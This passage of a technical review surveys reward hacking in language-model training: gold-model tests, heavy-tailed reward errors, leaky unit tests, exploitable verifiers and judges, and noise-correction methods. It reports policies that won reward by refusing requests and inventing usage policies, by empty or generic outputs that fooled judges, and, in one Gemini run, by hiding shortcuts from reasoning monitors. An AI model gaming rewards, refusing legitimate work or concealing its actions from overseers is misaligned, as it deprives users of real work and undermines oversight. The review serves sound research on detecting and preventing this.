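Policies trained on the ensemble still learned to exploit errors that all its members shared, and they showed the same patterns as policies trained on individual members. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

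Eisenstein and colleagues call their conclusions more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and training procedures, so the human labels may not explain all of the difference in their conclusions. But the shared errors are the kind described in the second row of the table, and random label flips are a poor way to produce them.

### Why Gaussian noise hides the worst case

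Adding independent noise to a gold score would not reproduce the peak that Gao and colleagues observed. They show that if gold scores follow a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal noise with mean zero, then:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise and the gold score have equal variances, answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy are on average 2 points above the mean on the gold score, and answers 6 points above are on average 3 points above. Noise halves the gain, but more optimisation never lowers the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to proxies scoring answers unlike those in their training data, such as unusually long ones.

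Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can protect against reward errors. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and find that the answer depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k above 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

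Suppose errors above some size t have probability q under the starting policy, and a new policy raises that probability to α while changing nothing else. The cost is:

KL = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q))

Setting α to 10/t raises the average error by at least about 10 points for any t. The table shows how many nats this requires for three kinds of tail.

| Error size t | New probability α | Power law (q = 1/t²) | Exponential (q = e^(−t)) | Standard normal |
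|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

Under the power law, the policy can get the same reward with less and less KL divergence by seeking larger and rarer errors. Under the exponential distribution, the required divergence stays near 10 nats, and under the normal distribution it grows very large.

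Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that stays so close to the starting one can hardly improve it, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while utility barely improves. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

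Their reassuring result needs more assumptions. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

Gaussian noise meets this second theorem's conditions on the error because it is light-tailed and independent of utility, whatever its variance. Adding it to the reward therefore tests the KL penalty in the case where theory supports it. Flipped 0/1 rewards cannot reveal the heavy-tailed failure either, because a bounded reward has no extreme values.

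A test of that failure would need errors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution and fixed for each output, because fresh zero-mean noise averages out.

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They searched for strings that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. These results make heavy-tailed errors unlikely in these models, although the tests measured the reward and not the error.

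But Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of utility, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either. Errors that worsen as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data are enough to produce the peaks in Gao and colleagues' curves, even without heavy tails.

### Two methods tested in both settings

Two 2025 papers each tested a method with a gold model and then in a more realistic setup. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) presents Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to attack the reward model. The attacker earns reward for answers that get a high score from the target model and a very low score from another reward model. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as rejected examples, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process once.

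In the gold-model test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, relabelled a preference dataset, and 8-billion-parameter proxies were trained on the new labels. Adv-RM raised the best gold score only slightly. Its main benefit came later in training, when the score fell much less than with an ordinary proxy. In the realistic test, the proxies were trained on the dataset's original preferences, and other models judged the policy. With Adv-RM, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training.

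Both tests therefore indicate that the method mostly delays or limits reward hacking. They have no common unit, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared. The best gold score alone would have suggested little practical benefit from Adv-RM. The added stability also required three times as much computing as conventional training.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a proxy is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They also trained the proxy to predict the next token in that data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that the proxy gave almost no probability. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Their method, BSPO, assigns unsupported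 tokens the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid them. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not discourage supported text that the starting policy was unlikely to produce.

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy. The gold score rose throughout training under BSPO, while most of the alternatives over-optimised. BSPO also did best when they flipped 15% of the labels for one proxy, although every method's gold score was lower than without the flipped labels.

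The more realistic test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained directly on a preference dataset, and GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting policy.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO came first in both settings, and ordinary PPO over-optimised in both. This is some evidence that the gold-model test can be used to choose the right method, but it comes from only three methods and two points in training. Win rates again cannot be compared directly with gold scores, so we cannot tell whether BSPO's advantage shrank in the realistic setup. That setup also used a larger reward model, so the source of the labels was not the only change. Its final evaluation still relied on a language model, GPT-4o, as the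 judge.

### When the gold model is wrong

The proxy's total error has two parts:

proxy score − true quality = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − true quality)

A gold-model experiment measures only the gap between the proxy reward model and the gold model. If an answer deserves 2 out of 10 but gets 8 from the gold model and 8.5 from the proxy, the experiment records an error of 0.5 instead of 6.5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they warn that errors may correlate across reward models.

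Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the models under test and PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. An evaluator that shares training data with the model it evaluates may also share its errors and miss the resulting reward hacking.

The gold model in the Adv-RM experiments, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, was also vulnerable to attack. When Bukharin and colleagues used their attacker on it, it sometimes gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, meaning that they preferred the answer the model had scored lower. Llama 405B, used as a judge, confirmed only 24%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which required the judge to give the same verdict with the answers in either order. But Bukharin and colleagues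 suggest that the attacks may also have worked on the judge.

The attacker in those experiments was looking for flaws, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that ordinary policy training can also discover them. Their gold judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

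Policies trained with the direct judges over-optimised in the familiar way, while those trained with the reasoning judges achieved very high gold scores, including on held-out prompts. By the usual standard of this test design, the reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking.

The outputs, however, showed that the policies had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rewarded these responses even though its instructions included safeguards against answers written to win high scores.

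A second judge might not have detected the problem either. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, a policy built on the small Llama-3.1-8B used the same strategy to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, placing it above much stronger models such as o4-mini. Kohli's panel had a similar weakness, as its nine judges amounted to about two independent votes.

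The reasoning judges produced these high-scoring policies only if they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Training them on its scores alone was not enough, and neither was giving the direct judges its scoring criteria. This is plausibly because a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also learns to overrate the same deceptive responses. If so, proxy and gold scores stay close because both are wrong, and a more faithful proxy makes hacking harder to detect in this experiment.

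Testing the judges on fixed answers would have given little warning, because after fine-tuning, the direct and reasoning judges differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge than in the policies they produced. Liu and colleagues identified the strategy by reading the policies' outputs, which takes little effort if the check starts with the highest-scoring ones.

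## Training on rewards with naturally occurring errors

Most verifiable rewards come from test suites, answer checkers and judges that people built for practical use, and these make errors that nobody introduced on purpose. When a policy trained on such a reward performs poorly, the cause may be these errors, hard problems or a short training run. An experimenter can separate these causes by correcting the reward and training again.

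### Comparing a flawed reward with its repair

The experimenter trains identical policies on two versions of a reward, with the same prompts, random seeds and number of steps. One version keeps its natural errors, and the other has as few of them as the experimenter can manage. The experimenter then scores both policies with the better instrument, on problems that neither saw in training. Two differences matter:

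inflation = training reward under the flawed version − training reward under the repaired version

harm = held-out score after the repaired version − held-out score after the flawed version

Suppose one policy is trained with a flawed checker and another with the repaired version. Late in training, the flawed checker accepts 70% of its policy's outputs and the repaired one accepts 60%, while both policies solve 45% of the held-out problems. The flaw inflated the reward by 10 points without lowering held-out performance. A researcher with only the flawed run would see a 70% reward and a 45% held-out score, and might attribute the gap to reward hacking even if the held-out problems were just harder.

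This design measures the effect of replacing one reward with another, which equals the effect of the original errors only if the repair adds no new errors. Zhu and Kang made the same kind of comparison between original and corrected labels for database queries.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran this comparison on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three unit tests each. A separate project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Some wrong programs pass the original tests but fail the extra ones, and they do so every time because the tests are deterministic.

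One set of policies trained on the original tests and the other on the extra tests alone, with five seeds per set. Each run lasted 400 steps on 250 exercises and used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Zhang then scored all the policies with the extra tests on 128 other MBPP exercises and 164 problems from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark.

Zhang preregistered the experiment by writing down the main comparison, the number of runs and the success criterion before the runs began. This stops a researcher from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. The original tests would count as nearly harmless if they lowered held-out accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

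With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the policies trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward in training than those trained with the extra tests. On the held-out problems, they scored only 0.20 points lower, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, and the upper bound was also below 1.5 points for both. If anything, the comparison favours the policies trained with the extra tests, since those tests also determined every policy's final score.

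The result is less reassuring given how little the policies learned. Both groups of Qwen policies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it.

Zhang also predicted, before training, which exercises would reward wrong programs. The untrained policy wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang calculated:

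leakiness = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones / programs that pass the original tests

The audit predicted false positives well. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between leakiness and the later share of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Controlling for the difficulty of the exercises barely changed the correlation. On the 77 training exercises with measurable leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Better tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the false positives.

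The audit predicts where the reward will be wrong, but Zhang could not show that it also predicts where the policy will perform worse. On 47 leaky held-out exercises, the Qwen policies trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the others. But five exercises accounted for 60% of that difference, and the difference had the opposite sign in the DeepSeek experiment.

### Why the false positives did not spread

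In the runs with the planted word "Certainly", the false positive rate climbed until the reward carried almost no information. Zhang instead found that false positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs from the early steps to the end of training. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek.

Part of the explanation is that a false positive and a true pass earn the same reward. For example, if three programs in a group of eight are right, two are wrong but pass, and three fail, all five passing programs get an advantage of +0.77 and the three failing ones get −1.29. Training reinforces the right programs and the false positives equally, so it doesn't push the policy from one kind toward the other.

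Equal rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Certainly" checker also rewarded right and wrong answers equally if they contained the word. But with that checker, the policy could get the reward on any problem by adding one word. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment seem to have had no such shared feature, so a policy that passed one exercise with a lucky wrong program had learned little that would help it pass the next. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

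The models also wrote these kinds of wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled from the untrained models and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in this set as among the trained policies' false positives (7 of 11 under another way of pooling the models). Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not introduce new ones.

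Still, in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training on those groups reinforced only code that failed the extra tests. If the effect of this builds up slowly, 400 steps might be too few to see it. Zhang therefore preregistered a second experiment of 800 steps with DeepSeek and Llama, using three seeds for each reward. The share of groups in which every passing program was a false positive did not grow.

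This second result is strong for only one of the models. A rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps would reliably have shown up in the deepseek runs. The Llama runs varied so much that a rise of four points over the whole run would have gone unnoticed about 63% of the time. Both models also trained on the same 250 exercises as before, so the extra steps provide little evidence about a larger or more varied set of tasks.

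### Wrong programs and wrong tests

Failing the extra tests does not prove that a program is wrong, because those tests have faults too. Some reject correct code, and others supply inputs that the exercise rules out or require one of several reasonable conventions. A correct program may also run out of time. Zhang tried to check the labels on two small samples, but both checks failed. In the first sample, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on properties of the tests, and in the second, closer inspection overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs that Zhang had marked as wrong.

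Zhang then audited all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules. The first version classed 68.84% of them as truly wrong. Zhang then found more faults in the extra tests and added rules to excuse them, which lowered the figure for the same policies to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. The final figure has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because false positives cluster by exercise.

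| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False positive share on leaky exercises minus the share on the others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The Llama figure in the last row had the least thorough audit, so it may fall further.

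The audit shows that the repaired reward removed many false positives but added false negatives, so part of the 8.37 points of inflation must be reward that the extra tests wrongly withheld. The 0.20-point difference is therefore between two rewards with different faults. It is still useful for deciding whether to replace the original tests with the extra ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

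Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs. Repair may be harder with larger policies. In an exploratory test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and scored a true pass above a false positive about 89% of the time when a small policy had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. The two sets of programs differ, so Zhang does not attribute the drop to the model judging its own work. But if errors from strong models are generally harder to recognise, a trustworthy second instrument will be hard to find for those models, where it is needed most.

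### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Repairing natural false negatives has produced more measurable gains. TinyV, a method that Gupta and Joshi survey, keeps a rule-based maths checker but has a small language model recheck every answer it rejects. The average score was 51.82 after training with the original checker and 54.46 after training with the false negatives repaired. The unrepaired errors slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Rechecking added only about 6% to the time of each training step, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody reported how often the language model accepts wrong answers.

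Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a large set of maths problems. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 41.0 before training. Training with rules alone raised it to 55.0, and adding a second check by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised it to 57.3. The second check increased training time by about a quarter, but longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules had missed even more correct answers, the second check added 3.6 points.

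If the checker accepts some correct answers in a group and rejects others, the false negatives get a negative advantage, and training makes the policy less likely to produce those answers. As with planted false negatives, the policy can avoid these rejections only if it controls what triggers them.

These losses of two or three points are larger than the 0.20-point loss that Zhang measured for leaky tests. This does not show that false negatives are worse in general, because the tasks, models and error rates differ, and Huang and colleagues compare the best checkpoint of each run. But strict checkers, which are commonly preferred, can also hurt training. Nor does a more accurate checker necessarily improve training by much. Gupta and Joshi mention a trained verifier that classifies answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

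### Verifiers and judges that policies learned to exploit

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the verifier model that gave the second opinion by fine-tuning it on labelled judgments. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it then accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. The share of its acceptances that were correct also rose, from 68% to 73%.

After about 450 training steps, the reward from this better verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o, the oracle, judged fewer and fewer answers correct. The policy had learned to produce certain outputs that contained no solution but passed the verifier. Training eventually collapsed. Even the best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone and below the 57.3 reached with the verifier before it was fine-tuned.

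Tests with hand-written adversarial answers would have been only a weak guide to which verifier training would exploit. The most successful of the main kinds of attack fooled the fine-tuned verifier 35.0% of the time and the original version 25.5% of the time, but training exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original version's flaws. They also trained with one of the discriminative verifiers that had resisted nearly all the attacks, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout.

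Process reward models were easier to exploit. These models score each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary verifier judges only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of them as the only reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition.

The Skywork reward model estimates how likely a partial solution is to succeed. The reward it gave rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the policy's accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The Qwen reward model is meant to identify the first wrong step in a solution. The reward it gave reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped doing mathematics and wrote only a generic opening sentence, which contains no wrong step.

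To find out what the Skywork model had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to new problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of the total gain of 0.395, so that part came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this part of the gain can hardly reflect sound reasoning.

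Tests on fixed outputs had suggested that style was not a problem, since a larger Skywork model's scores changed by only 0.02 on average when Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions. A direct search for text that would raise the reward was also misleading. It tripled the small Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions but failed against the Qwen model, yet the policy then exploited the Qwen model faster and more completely.

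The experiment had no comparison run with a correct reward, and the problems were far too hard for the policy. An accuracy of 3–4% is about one of the 30 problems in that year's competition. With so few right answers to reinforce, training would tend to favour almost any other way of getting reward. Difficulty is not the only cause, because Gupta and Joshi report another study in which accuracy on easy school maths fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model provided the reward for a policy of the same size. That study avoided the hacking by using the process reward model only when every answer in a group was wrong.

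Language models that judge whole answers can fail just as badly, though not in every run. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained models on yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen3-30B, and then on verdicts from the same judge fine-tuned on text that had fooled judges, using ten seeds for each. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on the competition problems of MATH and 3 of 10 on the easier GSM8K. No runs collapsed with the fine-tuned judge.

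According to Gupta and Joshi, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, and the runs that collapsed settled on their exploit within about 170 steps. Hardening the judge reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the false positives. A new search still found text that fooled the hardened judge.

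Because results vary between seeds, a test with only a few runs can miss a collapse. If 30% of runs collapse, as on GSM8K, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of three runs will collapse, and a 17% chance that none of five will, the number of runs in Zhang's main experiment. Many training studies report one run per setting, and a single run without a collapse is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

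Policies also learned to exploit a checker program. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the logic benchmark whose checker tests only predicted labels, the observed reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. By step 500, the gap was 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. A stricter checker, which also tests whether a solution still works when the problem is rewritten in an equivalent form, kept the gap near zero.

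### A penalty on written reasoning

Natural errors also arise when developers apply a sound reward to the wrong part of the output. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut it had taken.

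The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to these features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as frequent (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

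In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This second run used the repaired version of the reward, so the penalty probably caused the change. The evidence is thin because the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, and the quoted passage compares it with only one other run.

Unlike the other errors, this one also made it less reliable to detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning, as developers often do. Counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have suggested that hacking was declining, while the solutions indicated that it was increasing. A test of a method against reward hacking therefore needs an oracle that examines what the policy did, in addition to any monitor of its reasoning.

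### Reaching an error and profiting from it

The harm from natural errors varies widely compared with that from random flips and planted loopholes. Zhang's leaky tests did far less damage than the planted words and near-misses that stalled or destroyed learning in arithmetic, but the empty answers and generic openings were far more harmful than random flips usually are.

Some judges clearly harm training more than random errors at the same rate would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of the answers used to measure accuracy were right, 81% corresponds to a Youden's J of 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. With random errors, a J of 0.62 should only slow learning, so these judges' errors must have had some structure that made them more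 harmful, whether or not the policy exploited it.

The two conditions for exploiting a planted trick help explain this range. The policy has to produce the output that triggers the error, and that output has to earn more reward on average than honest attempts. In Zhang's experiment, about 60% of the programs passed the original tests, and most of those also passed the extra tests. In the AIME experiment, honest solutions were almost never right, while a generic sentence earned full reward every time. The conditional advantage of a planted trigger measures part of this difference, but calculating it requires knowing the trigger in advance.

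A stronger policy may find flaws that a weaker one misses, but it also has less to gain from them. A result about natural errors is therefore specific to the policy, reward and tasks tested. A team that reuses Zhang's test suites with a larger model or longer programs would have to repeat the comparison to know whether the false positives are still harmless.

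## Whether noise corrections work on real verifier and label errors

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, a training method can use these rates to adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. In tests with randomly flipped rewards, such corrections recover part of the lost accuracy. The gains are mostly smaller with real verifiers and reward models, and the one correction researchers have tried on wrong training labels brought no consistent gain.

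### The backward correction

When errors are random, an answer's average observed reward is the false positive rate plus J times its intended reward. The backward correction solves this equation for the intended reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, J is 0.6. An observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.17. These average back to the intended values:

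right answer: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.17) = 1

wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.17) = 0

The correction increases variance. The two corrected rewards are 1/J apart, which is 1.67 here but 10 when the rates are 0.4 and 0.5, so a single wrong verdict changes the reward more when J is small.

Cai and colleagues derived this correction for language models. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) developed a similar one from earlier work on classifiers trained with mislabelled data. Both papers cite judges being fooled by superficial cues as a reason for a correction, yet they model the verifier's errors as random.

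Suppose the same checker also accepts every answer that contains some trick. While the trick is rare, the overall error rates hardly change, and the average rewards are:

| Output | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer with the trick | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The correction increases the trick's lead over a right answer from 0.3 to 0.5. If the trick spreads until the false positive rate is 0.6, and the experimenter updates the estimate, J falls to 0.1 and the trick receives a reward of 4. If the false positive rate rises above 0.7, J becomes negative and the formula gives rejected answers a higher reward than accepted ones.

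Unintentional errors can cause this problem too. Zhang contrasts the random noise these methods assume with real test suites, which accept the same wrong program every time. Such a program also earns 1.5 on every attempt.

*CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models, estimates two error rates for each example from a small amount of clean feedback. Its correction is unbiased if those estimates are right, and it requires the two rates to add up to less than 1. An output that the checker always accepts fails this condition. It gets a reward of 1 whether it is right or wrong, so no formula can recover the intended reward.

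### The forward correction and normalization

Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. It weights the updates so that right answers get no push on average and wrong answers get a push downwards. With a false negative rate of 0.3, a weight of +0.3 for accepted answers and −0.7 for rejected ones has this effect:

right answer: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

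wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6

Making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely, since the probabilities add up to 1. The weights are not divided by J, so they stay small however noisy the verifier is. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and remained stable under heavier noise. However, the trick still gets +0.3 every time, which is more than a right answer gets on average.

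GRPO's normalization would cancel either correction if the rewards were normalized after being corrected. For example, the backward correction turns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 1.5, −0.17, −0.17 and −0.17. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.72, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. The correction therefore has to be applied after normalization, as Gupta and Joshi point out, or the normalization has to change.

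The main version of El Mansouri and colleagues' correction uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels the false positive rate, so when the whole dataset shares one pair of error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty without changing which answers the reward favours. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty and larger updates would have the same effect, so it is a useful control.

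The other version keeps GRPO but divides by an estimate of the intended rewards' standard deviation. If the checker accepts half of a large group, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.69, of which 0.47 comes from the checker's random errors. The remaining 0.22 is the variance of the intended rewards in a group where two-thirds of the answers are right. Dividing by the estimate changes how much each group contributes to training, but not the order of the answers within a group.

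### Gains under injected errors

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at known rates and trained small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K. The table shows final accuracy at the mildest and harshest of four of the noise settings they tested.

| Model | False positive and false negative rates | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
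| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every setting, but much of the loss often remained. On the harder MATH problems, noise rates of 0.3 and 0.4 lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction raised it to 31.6%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. A corrected reward is right on average, but the policy still needs more samples to learn from it.

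At the milder rates, the corrected Llama model scored 5 points higher than the one trained on clean rewards. The correction is only meant to restore the clean training signal, so the gap must have another cause. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the gap may just be chance variation between runs.

These models had a lot to gain from noise correction because they were trained with a KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that random errors slow learning, and a KL penalty can turn that slowdown into a lasting loss of performance.

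Cai and colleagues also injected a systematic error by making the checker's false negatives depend on the answer's format. According to Gupta and Joshi, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. The method can therefore help with some non-random errors. But these were false negatives, which withhold reward from correct answers and give the policy nothing to exploit.

### Gains with real verifiers and reward models

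With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues had to estimate the false negative rate during training. They had a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and 100 of the 600 it rejects are also correct. It has then rejected 100 of the 500 correct answers, a false negative rate of 20%. Rechecking a random sample of the rejections without error would give roughly that figure.

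The estimate depends heavily on the second verifier's accuracy. If it erred as often as the language-model judge that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, it would accept 84 of the 100 right answers and 168 of the 500 wrong ones. The estimated false negative rate would then be 252 / 652 = 39%, almost twice the true rate. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that the method scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than training on the rule-based reward alone.

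*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar correction to another real verifier, a vision-based judge of whether an agent has completed a task on a computer.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the reward models' error rates before training. They set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. They counted how often each reward model accepted the altered answers and rejected the intact ones. Llama3.1-8B-ORM had a false positive rate of 21.6% and a false negative rate of 32.4%. AceMath-7B-RM rarely accepted wrong answers but rejected many right ones.

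With samples of this size, the estimate of J should be within about 18% to 24% of its true value. This margin covers only sampling error. An altered number may also be easier for a reward model to detect than the policy's own mistakes. If AceMath-7B-RM accepted 20% of the policy's wrong answers instead of the measured 2%, J would be 0.41 instead of 0.59, and the correction would leave the training signal about 30% too weak. The method tolerates a uniform mistake like this fairly well because it changes only the strength of the signal, but this reasoning does not extend to errors that favour particular outputs.

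Under Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 points with either reward model. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 4.5 points with one reward model and 6.7 points with the other. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

A further comparison, using ordinary GRPO and Qwen3-0.6B, suggests how much of this could be chance:

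| Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected rewards, usual normalization | Corrected rewards, adjusted normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The drop from 76.5% to 72.8% probably reflects chance variation between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues take it as confirmation that correcting the rewards alone is not enough, but by their own argument the usual normalization cancels that correction completely, so the first two columns should be equal. The 3.7-point drop is larger than four of the six gains on maths, so the sizes of those gains are uncertain. All six gains were positive, though, which would be unlikely if the correction did nothing.

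### Supposedly wrong labels that were right

All these experiments concern faulty verdicts on an answer, whereas Zhu and Kang studied wrong answer keys.

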